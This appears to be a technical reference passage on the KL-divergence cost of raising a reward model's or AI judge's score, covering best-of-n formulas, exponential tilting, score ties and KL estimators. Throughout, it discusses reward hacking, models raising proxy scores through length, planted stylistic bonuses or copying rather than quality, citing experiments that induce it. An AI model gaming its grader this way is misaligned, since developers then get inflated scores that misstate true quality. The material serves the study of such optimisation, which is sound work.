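# The KL cost of raising a reward score through style and through quality

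## What it means for a feature to be cheap to change

Developers usually finish training a language model by optimising it against a score. This takes far more graded responses than people can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million sampled responses in training, but at most 60,000 human labels. A second model therefore grades the responses. It may be a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which response a person would prefer, or an AI judge, a general-purpose language model that grades according to written instructions. Its score is the proxy reward. What developers actually want, such as a helpful or accurate answer, is the true reward.

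A model can raise its proxy reward by giving better answers or, under many graders, longer ones. We can compare these changes using KL divergence, the standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. A feature is cheap to change if changing it adds a lot to the score for a small increase in KL divergence.

The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before optimisation, usually already fine-tuned on example answers. True reward takes a lot of work to observe, so experiments often substitute a large reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as this "gold" standard, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and tracked both scores during optimisation.

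Two common ways to optimise a proxy reward are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and most implementations subtract a KL penalty that grows as the policy departs from the reference policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps up to date, Lambert (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation as of 2026.

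### KL divergence, and why developers limit it

To compute the KL divergence K for one prompt, take the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average over the new policy's own responses:

K = Σ p_new(y) · ln [ p_new(y) / p_ref(y) ]

K is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference policy is a fair coin and the new policy is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.53, tails contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.16, and the total is 0.37 nats. Two identical coins would give zero. Swapping the two policies, so that the 90% coin is the reference, gives 0.51 nats. Because the order matters, K is not a distance in the strict sense. In a language model the outcomes are whole responses, and experimenters average K over many prompts. For best-of-n, K depends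 almost entirely on n.

Developers limit K mainly because a policy far from the reference policy can produce responses unlike those the grader was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained their reward model on samples from the reference policy, warned of this problem. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave the same reason for their penalty and added that it helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

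AI judges have a similar weakness, even when nobody has trained them on the reference policy's responses, because developers tend to validate them on such responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the reference policy almost always gives a good answer and occasionally gives a bad one that the judge overrates. For example, if 1% of answers are bad, and the judge scores them one point above the good ones when they deserve one point below, its mean squared error on the reference policy's own answers is only 0.04, so it looks accurate. Yet moving 1.6 nats from the reference policy toward higher scores makes half of all answers bad. A KL limit protects against a rare error only if the limit is tight relative to the error's rarity. Making a 1% outcome certain takes 4.6 nats, the negative logarithm of its probability,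 according to a rule in OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target).

### The most score for a given amount of movement

To say what a change costs, one needs to know the most efficient way of making it. The exponential tilt supplies this. It multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

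p_λ(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z

Here r is the proxy reward, λ is the tilt strength and Z is the rescaling constant. At λ = 0 the policy is the reference policy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. If heads scores one point and tails none, a tilt of λ = 2.2 multiplies the odds of heads by exp(2.2), or about 9, which turns the fair coin into one that lands heads about 90% of the time.

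No policy gets a higher average proxy reward than the tilted policy at the same K. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average of r minus K/λ. This objective equals (ln Z − D)/λ, where D is the KL divergence of the policy from the tilted policy. Only D depends on the policy, and it is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. A policy with the same K and a higher average reward would have a higher objective value than the tilted policy, which is impossible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same result as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

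Actual training falls short of this ideal. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with an estimate of the tilted one, they found a significant gap after two million samples, which more training largely closed. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for similar results, and pointed out that a policy can change in ways that increase K without changing either the proxy or the gold reward. The KL cost of a change therefore means the smallest K that raises the average of a feature, or of a score, by a given amount, and a real run uses at least that much.

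The literature is inconsistent about symbols. Ziegler and colleagues use β for the weight of the KL penalty, as does *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), so their tilt is exp(r/β). Dandapanthula and colleagues write the tilt as exp(βr). Gao and colleagues use α and β for the coefficients of curves fitted to measured rewards. From here on, λ is the tilt strength, as in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), 1/λ is the penalty weight, and α and β are used only for coefficients of fitted curves.

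### A judge that slightly favours longer answers

The simplest useful model of an imperfect grader splits its score in two:

proxy = q + b·s

Here q is quality, s is a stylistic feature such as length, and b is the judge's weight on that feature. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, and the judge, scoring out of ten, adds 0.2 points for every extra hundred words. If two answers give the same advice and one is 300 words longer, the longer one scores 0.6 points higher.

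Length is the standard example. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), human raters struggle to evaluate complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and reward models then learn to favor longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage of their largest feedback-trained model over its supervised counterpart. The other two thirds remained after correcting for length, so the model could raise its reward through both length and quality in the same run.

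Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, base an experiment on nearly the same equation. They model a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. They then introduce a bias by adding a fixed bonus (0.5 in the main runs) to a clean judge's score whenever a response shows a chosen feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. They record the clean score separately, so they can see which part of the total is rising.

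For a real judge, b has to be estimated. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear fit to its scores, and they stress that these depend on which responses are used in the fit. A value of b estimated on a benchmark may therefore not hold for the responses of an optimised policy. The sign of b is also uncertain. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Three favoured the padded answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and a Claude model leaned toward the shorter one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but several of the newer ones penalised verbosity, even preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones. With such a grader, if any stylistic change raises the score for little KL, it is writing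 less.

The last quantity to define is how much q and s vary. The within-prompt spread of a feature is its standard deviation among the reference policy's responses to a single prompt, written σq for quality and σs for style. Variation between prompts doesn't count because the policy doesn't choose the prompt. For example, it can't gain anything from the fact that recipes run longer than answers to yes-or-no questions. If quality and style are uncorrelated within a prompt, the variance of the proxy reward is V = σq² + b²σs². This assumption is restrictive. Wang and colleagues found that training exploited a planted bias sooner when the feature tended to appear in responses that also did the task well, and a model with independent q and s cannot reproduce that result.

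### Three things that "cheap" can mean

People call a stylistic feature cheap for at least three reasons: the judge gives it a large weight, it is easy to describe, or the reference policy already varies it a lot. At least for small changes, the KL cost per unit of proxy reward depends only on the judge's weight, b, multiplied by the feature's spread under the reference policy.

The weight can't do this alone, because its size depends on the units. A judge that adds 0.2 points per hundred words also adds 0.002 points per word, and nothing about the cost of longer answers has changed. The product b·σs has no such problem. It is the number of points of proxy reward that one standard deviation of the feature is worth. Take two invented features, a closing summary and an inspirational quotation, and a judge that pays twice as much for the quotation:

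| Feature | Share of reference answers | Judge's weight b | b × spread | Nats to gain 0.05 points | Nats to gain 0.20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.37 |
| Inspirational quotation | 1% | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.46 |

The quotation has the larger weight, but using it to gain the first 0.05 points takes about three times as much KL as using the summary. By 0.20 points the gap has nearly closed, because nine in ten answers now have a summary and few are left to add one to. So the feature's spread matters most at the start, and its whole distribution matters later.

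Under the definitions above, a given change in how often a feature appears takes the same number of nats whatever weight b the judge gives the feature, and b determines how much the change raises the score. One result from Wang and colleagues fits this. They trained with planted bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and in one setting, where the bonus went to a rigid output format, the format's share among high-scoring responses took about 140 training steps to go from 20% to 30% whichever bonus they used. This is weak confirmation because training steps are not nats, and their algorithm, GRPO, normally rescales rewards within each group of responses to a prompt, which would reduce the bonus's effect in any case.

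A behaviour can be easy to describe in a prompt and still have a high K, because K depends only on how probable the behaviour was under the reference policy, given the prompts actually in use. The 4-billion-parameter model in Wang and colleagues' experiments followed an instruction like "End with a blessing" 98.7% of the time. But when they added a reward bonus for blessing phrases and trained on a set of instruction-following prompts, the model never learned to exploit it. With the same bonus on health questions, it was exploiting the bonus by step 68. They hypothesise that such phrases are rare in the instruction-following setting, so training had little to reinforce.

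Copying in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues is the opposite case, because the reference policy already did it. Their untrained summariser sometimes copied text from the source. Those summaries were accurate, and nobody had told the raters to penalise copying. On news articles, the share of summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10% to 78%. On Reddit posts, it rose from 1% to 28%, even though the KL penalty was less than a third as heavy. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The easily changed feature was also partly a good one here, since copied sentences are usually true.

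The definitions don't imply that style has a lower KL cost than quality. In the tablecloth example, suppose the reference policy's answers have a standard deviation of 150 words in length and one point in quality. One standard deviation of length is then worth 0.3 points of proxy reward, against 1 point for quality. For small gains, the KL cost is inversely proportional to the square of these figures, so a given gain takes about eleven times as many nats through length as through quality. On a question that the model nearly always answers correctly, quality might vary by only 0.1 points and length by as much as before. With the same judge and the same bias, a given gain then takes about nine times as many nats through quality as through length. Which feature has the lower KL cost depends on b, σs and σq for the prompts in the training set, so a developer has to measure all three.

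## Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL costs are only useful to someone who knows how many nats a policy has used. For best-of-n, a short formula gives K from n. It works well for long answers and continuous scores, but badly for judges that often give several answers the same score. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such formula, so developers have to estimate K from samples.

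### The formula for best-of-n

The rank u of a response to a prompt is the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. A response with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If scores vary continuously and never tie, the rank of a response sampled from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range.

Best-of-n keeps the highest of n independent ranks. The winner's rank is below u only if all n ranks are below u, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). For n = 4, this density is 4 at the top rank, so the best responses become four times as likely. At the median it is 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so a median response becomes half as likely.

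Selection depends on a response only through its rank, so n·u^(n−1) is also the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. K is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winners:

K = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln[ n·u^(n−1) ] du = ln n + (n−1) · ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Integrating the last one by parts gives

∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du = [ u^n · ln u ] − ∫ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n

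and therefore

K = ln n − (n−1)/n

| n | ln n | K (nats) | Winner's average rank, n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.999 |
| 60,000 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 0.99998 |

The ln n column gives the KL divergence for a strict cut, where a developer keeps sampling until a response lands in the top 1/n. OpenAI's post mentions ln n as the naive guess for best-of-n. For large n, this guess is too high by about one nat, because best-of-n sometimes returns a response from below the cut.

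The formula depends only on n, not on the prompt or the grader. Best-of-16 uses 1.84 nats whether the grader is a careful reward model or a rule that prefers answers late in the alphabet. K grows slowly with n, and each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes 60,000 samples per prompt, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion.

### When the formula is only an upper bound

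Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on K. Researchers had treated it as exact for several years. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. For n = 4, the true K is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the policy returns the better output almost every time and K rises toward ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

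The same thing happens whenever the highest-scoring response has an appreciable probability ε under the reference policy. Once best-of-n returns that response nearly every time, drawing more samples has almost no effect, and K levels off at ln(1/ε). The same formula gave the 4.6 nats needed to make a 1% outcome certain.

Language models have an enormous number of possible responses, so the formula is often close anyway. Let δ be the probability of the reference policy's most likely response. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates K by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. For best-of-64, the error is below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about one in a million. Long answers easily meet this condition. Models generate text one token at a time, usually a word or part of one, and even if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token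 answer has a probability below one in a billion. The condition is also stricter than necessary. In Beirami and colleagues' examples with L equally likely responses, the formula stays accurate as long as n is well below L.

The formula fails on short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested it with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", and it was already loose at n ≈ 20. They picked the prompts by hand, so we can't tell from this test how common the problem is in a typical prompt set.

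For such cases they propose an estimator that uses the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-n actually selected. Write A = (1−ε)^n for the probability that n draws all miss that response. Then

K ≈ A · [ ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1−A) · ln[ (1−A)/ε ]

averaged over many selected responses. When ε is tiny compared with 1/n, A is close to 1 and the expression reduces to the usual formula. When ε is much larger than 1/n, A is close to 0 and it becomes ln(1/ε). In the two-output example with n = 4 it gives 0.50 nats, much nearer to the true 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it never falls below the true K either, which tens of thousands of random numerical trials support but no proof does. It can be noisy if a rare, high-scoring response turns up in some draws and not in others.

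Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound in a way that makes it easier to see where KL is lost. The proof replaces each rank u with x = −ln(1−u), which turns a uniform variable into an exponential one. Any distribution of scores, with or without ties, comes from applying a non-decreasing function to an exponential variable, and the best of n scores is that function applied to the largest of n exponentials. The KL divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single one is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n, since substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) gives the integral above. Applying the function to both variables can reduce the KL divergence between them but can't increase it (the data processing inequality), so the formula bounds K from above.

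If the scores are continuous and every response has its own score, the function is reversible and the formula is exact. Where scores tie, the function is flat and maps many values of x to one score, so the differences between those values no longer contribute to K. Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two responses share a score. Mroueh assumes only that best-of-n picks among responses with the same score in the same proportions as the reference policy, which is true if ties are broken at random. Later theoretical papers use the inequality, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026).

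### Judges that give the same score to many answers

An AI judge that grades in whole numbers turns the two-output example into an everyday case. Suppose it gives every answer to some prompt either an 8 or a 9. There may be millions of different answers, none of them likely, but selection can only distinguish two groups. With random tie-breaking, the true K depends only on how the scores are distributed:

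K = Σ w_j · ln( w_j / p_j )

Here p_j is the share of reference responses with score j, and w_j is the share of best-of-n winners with that score. We get w_j by raising the share of reference responses scoring j or less to the power n, then subtracting the share scoring less than j, also raised to the power n. The table compares the formula with the true K when 20%, 50% or 80% of reference responses get the higher of two scores.

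| n | Formula | 20% get the top score | 50% get the top score | 80% get the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

If 80% of answers already get the top score, best-of-64 moves the policy by 0.22 nats, but the formula gives fourteen times as much. Beirami and colleagues' estimator also returns the formula's value, because it uses the probability of the individual response, which is tiny here. A histogram of the judge's scores for each prompt is enough to calculate the correct value, provided the judge always gives the same answer the same score.

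Ties on this scale occur in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 68% in the table's 20% and 80% columns. Choosing the best of four answers by these scores achieved 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have. The four answers came from several different models and system prompts, so the tie rate for repeated samples from one reference policy may differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports ties in 49% and 37% of pairs on two benchmarks, after excluding pairs with identical outputs. In a small best-of-8 test in that paper, the judge's choices were no more accurate than random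 ones, however ties were broken. The formula would give 1.20 nats for that selection.

A finer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale sharply reduced ties under some methods of extracting a score, but not when the score was the judge's most likely one. Taking the mean of the judge's probability distribution over scores worked better. Landesberg instead asked the judge to compare two answers directly, which cut ties from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. Either change should also bring K closer to the formula. A developer who replaces a coarse judge with a finer one and keeps n the same is therefore optimising harder than before, including against any biases the finer judge has.

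Tie-breaking rules matter for the same reason. Keeping the first of the tied answers is equivalent to choosing among them at random, because the draws are independent. Keeping the shortest adds a second criterion, so it increases K and also selects for brevity.

### Estimating KL for a trained policy

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of whole responses in ways that no simple formula describes, and there are far too many responses to sum over. But a language model does give the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a response is the product of these. The log-ratio for a whole response is therefore a sum over its tokens. To estimate K:

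1. Sample responses from the new policy.
2. For each token, subtract its log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the new one.
3. Add up the differences within each response, then average over responses and prompts.

Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the new policy and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6 under the reference policy. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which sum to 1.10 nats, and this sum is the answer's value in the average. The samples must come from the new policy. Averaging the same log-ratio over the reference policy's samples estimates the negative of the reverse divergence, which for the 90% coin would give −0.51 instead of 0.37.

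This estimate is right on average but noisy. Single responses often have negative log-ratios, and with few samples the average can be negative too, although K never is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, measured the noise for pairs of normal distributions. When the true K was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of one sample was 20 times K, and when K was 0.5 it was twice K. Both figures match a standard deviation of √(2K), which implies that an estimate accurate to within 10% takes about 200/K samples. That is 40,000 samples for the smaller divergence, 400 for the larger, and 20 at 10 nats. Real responses don't follow a normal distribution, but the pattern explains why KL estimates from early in training, when K is small, are unreliable.

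Schulman suggested a less noisy alternative, usually called k3. It averages (r − 1) − ln r, where r is the reference probability divided by the new probability. This has the same mean as the plain estimate and is never negative, and in his example with a K of 0.005 it cut the standard deviation from 20 times K to 1.4 times K. When the policy has moved further, k3 can be much noisier than the plain estimate. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured K over 512 prompts. With one sampled response per prompt, the plain estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The large standard deviation came from negative reviews, which the reference policy wrote often and the trained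 policy almost never wrote, so r was enormous whenever one was sampled.

Amini and colleagues recommend computing the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adding these values along the response. The only randomness left is in which text was sampled. The resulting estimate is never negative and has the same mean, and in their test its standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. The method needs no additional samples, but it requires both models' probabilities for every possible token, which many training logs don't include.

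Two runs with the same nominal penalty weight can end at quite different values of K, so the weight is no substitute for measuring K. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that an unbiased estimate of K can still push the model's parameters in the wrong direction, depending on where the code inserts it. If the plain log-ratio goes directly into the training loss, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise to the run but has no effect as a KL penalty. Using k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, also gives a biased gradient, though their runs with it were stable. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies one source of such errors, which is summing the gradients for individual tokens without accounting for each token's effect on later ones.

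### Per token or per response

Training software may show KL per token, but K in this reference is always per response. If a policy's divergence stays at 0.02 nats per token while training doubles the length of its answers from 200 to 400 tokens, K rises from 4 to 8 nats, but a per-token chart shows a flat line.

Extra tokens add to K only where the new policy's next-token probabilities differ from the reference policy's, so the KL per token is not fixed. Consider a policy that discards the shorter half of the reference policy's answers. Every remaining answer is exactly twice as likely as before, so its log-ratio is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. The per-token figure is ten times smaller for the 1,000-token answer, although both answers contribute the same amount to K.

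Multiplying average length by average per-token KL doesn't reliably recover K either. Suppose half of a policy's answers have 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each and half have 900 tokens at 0.03. The short answers total 1 nat each and the long ones 27, so K, the average, is 14. But the average length of 500 times the average rate of 0.02 is 10.

The choice between summing and averaging also affects what a penalty discourages. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) shows that a fixed weight on the summed divergence acts like a per-token weight multiplied by the length of the response, which can favour shorter outputs. Switching to a per-token average removes this pressure, but the penalty then does somewhat less to counter a judge that rewards length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, has a related problem because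 it uses the summed log-ratio as the reward. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) removes this reward's dependence on length by averaging over tokens, or by comparing equal numbers of tokens from the two responses.

Length can't substitute for K in practice. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found only a weak correlation between length and K across DPO-trained policies. Some policies trained with a length correction wrote answers no longer than those of more heavily penalised policies, yet had significantly higher KL and won more comparisons. The extra KL evidently came from changes in something other than length.

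### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n

Even with accurate measurements, a nat of KL from reinforcement learning isn't equivalent to a nat from best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same reward and to over-optimise. They attribute both differences to how the two methods search. Best-of-n always draws from the reference policy, so KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning starts each step from where the previous one ended, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Steady movement in one direction would be expected to produce this growth, since KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes.

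The best-of-n formula probably doesn't explain the gap. Gao and colleagues used it for their best-of-n results, but it can only overstate K, so correcting it would make best-of-n look even more efficient. Ideal reinforcement learning would be at least as efficient as best-of-n, because it would produce the exponential tilt, and no policy gets more proxy reward from a given K. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified class of models, that best-of-n comes close to that optimum as responses get longer and n grows with them. The excess K in reinforcement learning must therefore come from how training works in practice.

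Noise in the training signal seems to affect how much reward a model gains for a given KL. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimate of the KL gradient and 18 with their more exact version. Of the models with the best reward for their KL, 76% were trained with the more exact version.

Another part may be the reward-neutral changes that Gao and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its answers with "Certainly", and training happens to make all of them open this way. This change adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of KL. If the judge ignores the opening, and the opening is unrelated to the rest of the answer, a policy that needed 2 nats for its gain in reward now has a KL of 5 nats. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with very little KL.

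For this reason they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. It works well within one method, where their results follow smooth curves in K. But a limit of 3 nats that proved safe in a best-of-64 experiment is little help in deciding when to stop a reinforcement learning run. They suggest the proxy reward as another possible measure. The gold rewards from the two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold and later reaches a higher gold reward.

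## How reward grows with the square root of KL

The most proxy reward a policy can gain at a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy depends on how the reference policy's scores are distributed. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain is σ√(2K), so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. Real scores depart from this formula mainly because the reference policy produces very high scores more or less often than a normal distribution predicts. If the upper tail is heavy enough, some policies can raise the average score enormously while K stays close to zero.

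### The normal case

Take one prompt, and suppose the reference policy's scores are normal with mean μ and spread σ. The exponential tilt multiplies the density of each score r by exp(λr). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + λr = −(r − μ − λσ²)²/(2σ²) + λμ + λ²σ²/2

The first term on the right is the exponent of another normal distribution, with the same spread and a mean that is higher by λσ². The remaining terms don't depend on r, and they equal ln Z, the logarithm of the rescaling constant. To find K, average the log-ratio λr − ln Z over the new policy's responses, whose mean score is μ + λσ²:

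K = λ(μ + λσ²) − (λμ + λ²σ²/2) = λ²σ²/2

The tilt therefore gains λσ² and costs λ²σ²/2 nats. Eliminating λ gives

gain = σ√(2K), or K = gain²/(2σ²)

| Gain in proxy reward | KL cost (nats) | Nats per spread gained | Reference responses scoring below the new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 2σ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 97.7% |
| 3σ | 4.5 | 1.5 | 99.9% |

The KL needed to raise reward grows with the square of the gain, so a figure in nats per point of reward is meaningful only if the size of the gain is also given. A developer can report either the KL for a stated gain or the coefficient 1/(2σ²), where σ is the spread of scores for a prompt. Multiplying this coefficient by the square of any gain gives the KL required. A one-point gain takes 0.125 nats if the spread is 2 points, where the coefficient is 0.125, and 2 nats if the spread is 0.5 points, where the coefficient is 2.

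At tilt strength λ, a small further gain in reward increases KL by λ nats per point, whatever the distribution of scores. Ideal training with a KL penalty weight of 1/λ therefore stops where one more nat would add only 1/λ points.

The spread of scores differs between prompts, and the tilt applies the same λ to all of them, so it uses more KL on prompts whose scores vary more. The formula still holds for averages over prompts if σ is the root mean square of the within-prompt spreads. Best-of-n uses about the same KL on every prompt, so its average gain depends on the plain average of the spreads. If half the prompts have a spread of 0.5 and half have 1.5, the root mean square is 1.12 and the average is 1, and this difference alone gives the tilt a 12% advantage.

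### An upper limit for other distributions

Few graders give exactly normal scores, but for many other distributions the formula is still an upper limit. A score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, under the reference policy,

ln E[exp(λ(r − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ

Roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with spread σ. Mroueh proved that no policy can then gain more than σ√(2K), so a better training algorithm can't get past this limit. The proof starts from an entropy inequality, which holds for any policy and any function f of the response:

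E_new[f] ≤ K + ln E_ref[exp(f)]

It follows from the earlier argument that no policy beats the tilted one, with f in place of λr. Setting f = λ(r − μ), applying the sub-Gaussian condition and dividing by λ gives

gain ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

This is true for every positive λ, so we can pick the one that makes the right side smallest, λ = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and they add up to σ√(2K).

The proof does not require r to be the score that training optimises, so the same limit applies to true reward, length and any other sub-Gaussian quantity, each with its own σ. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, apply it to true reward and add a second limit that comes from the grader's training data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent normal draws, the grader learns from M pairwise comparisons, and each response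 has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however large K is. With pM = 1,000, this second limit is 3.9σ, which the first limit reaches at K = 7.6 nats.

The σ in the limit can be larger than the standard deviation. Any score confined to a range of width w is sub-Gaussian with σ = w/2, so a judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't yield a gain above 5√(2K). This limit is loose if scores usually vary by a point or so. Using the standard deviation instead can give the wrong answer for a rare feature. The inspirational quotation in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so the formula implies that a 0.20-point gain requires 2.0 nats, when it actually requires 0.46.

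### How close best-of-n comes

When scores are normally distributed, the expected gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n draws minus the mean. The table compares this gain with the limit at the same K, both in units of σ.

| n | K (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Limit, √(2K) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
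| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% |

The tilt would reach the same 1.77σ gain as best-of-16 with 1.56 nats, so best-of-16 uses about 18% more KL than necessary. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method that avoids nearly all of this excess when scores are uniform over a fixed range. It draws a Poisson-distributed number of samples instead of a fixed n, and its KL is within 0.007 nats of the tilt's.

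A developer doesn't have to assume a distribution at all. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the tilted policy gains exactly (K + K′)/λ, where K′ is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. (Their λ is the penalty weight, the inverse of the one here.) For normal scores K and K′ are equal, which gives the square-root formula again. They also show how to estimate the whole curve of gain against K before any training:

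1. Sample responses to a prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. Choose a λ and weight each response by exp(λr).
3. Subtract the plain mean score from the weighted mean score. This is the gain.
4. Multiply the weighted mean score by λ and subtract the logarithm of the average weight. This is K.
5. Repeat for other values of λ.

Suppose five responses score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With λ = 0.5, the weighted mean is 7.91, so the gain is 0.91 points, and K is 0.22 nats. The standard deviation is 1.41, so the square-root formula predicts a gain of 0.93. Five responses are far too few in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than a thousand per prompt, though their estimates settled more slowly at large λ, where a few high-scoring responses get most of the weight. With S samples, the estimate of K can't exceed ln S, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand samples.

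They compared real methods with this limit on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit for n up to 10,000. GRPO, DPO and PPO (a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short of it at every KL tested, even though the plotted runs were the best from an extensive search over training settings. So σ√(2K) is an upper bound on a trained policy's reward gain but a poor estimate of it.

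### What training runs looked like

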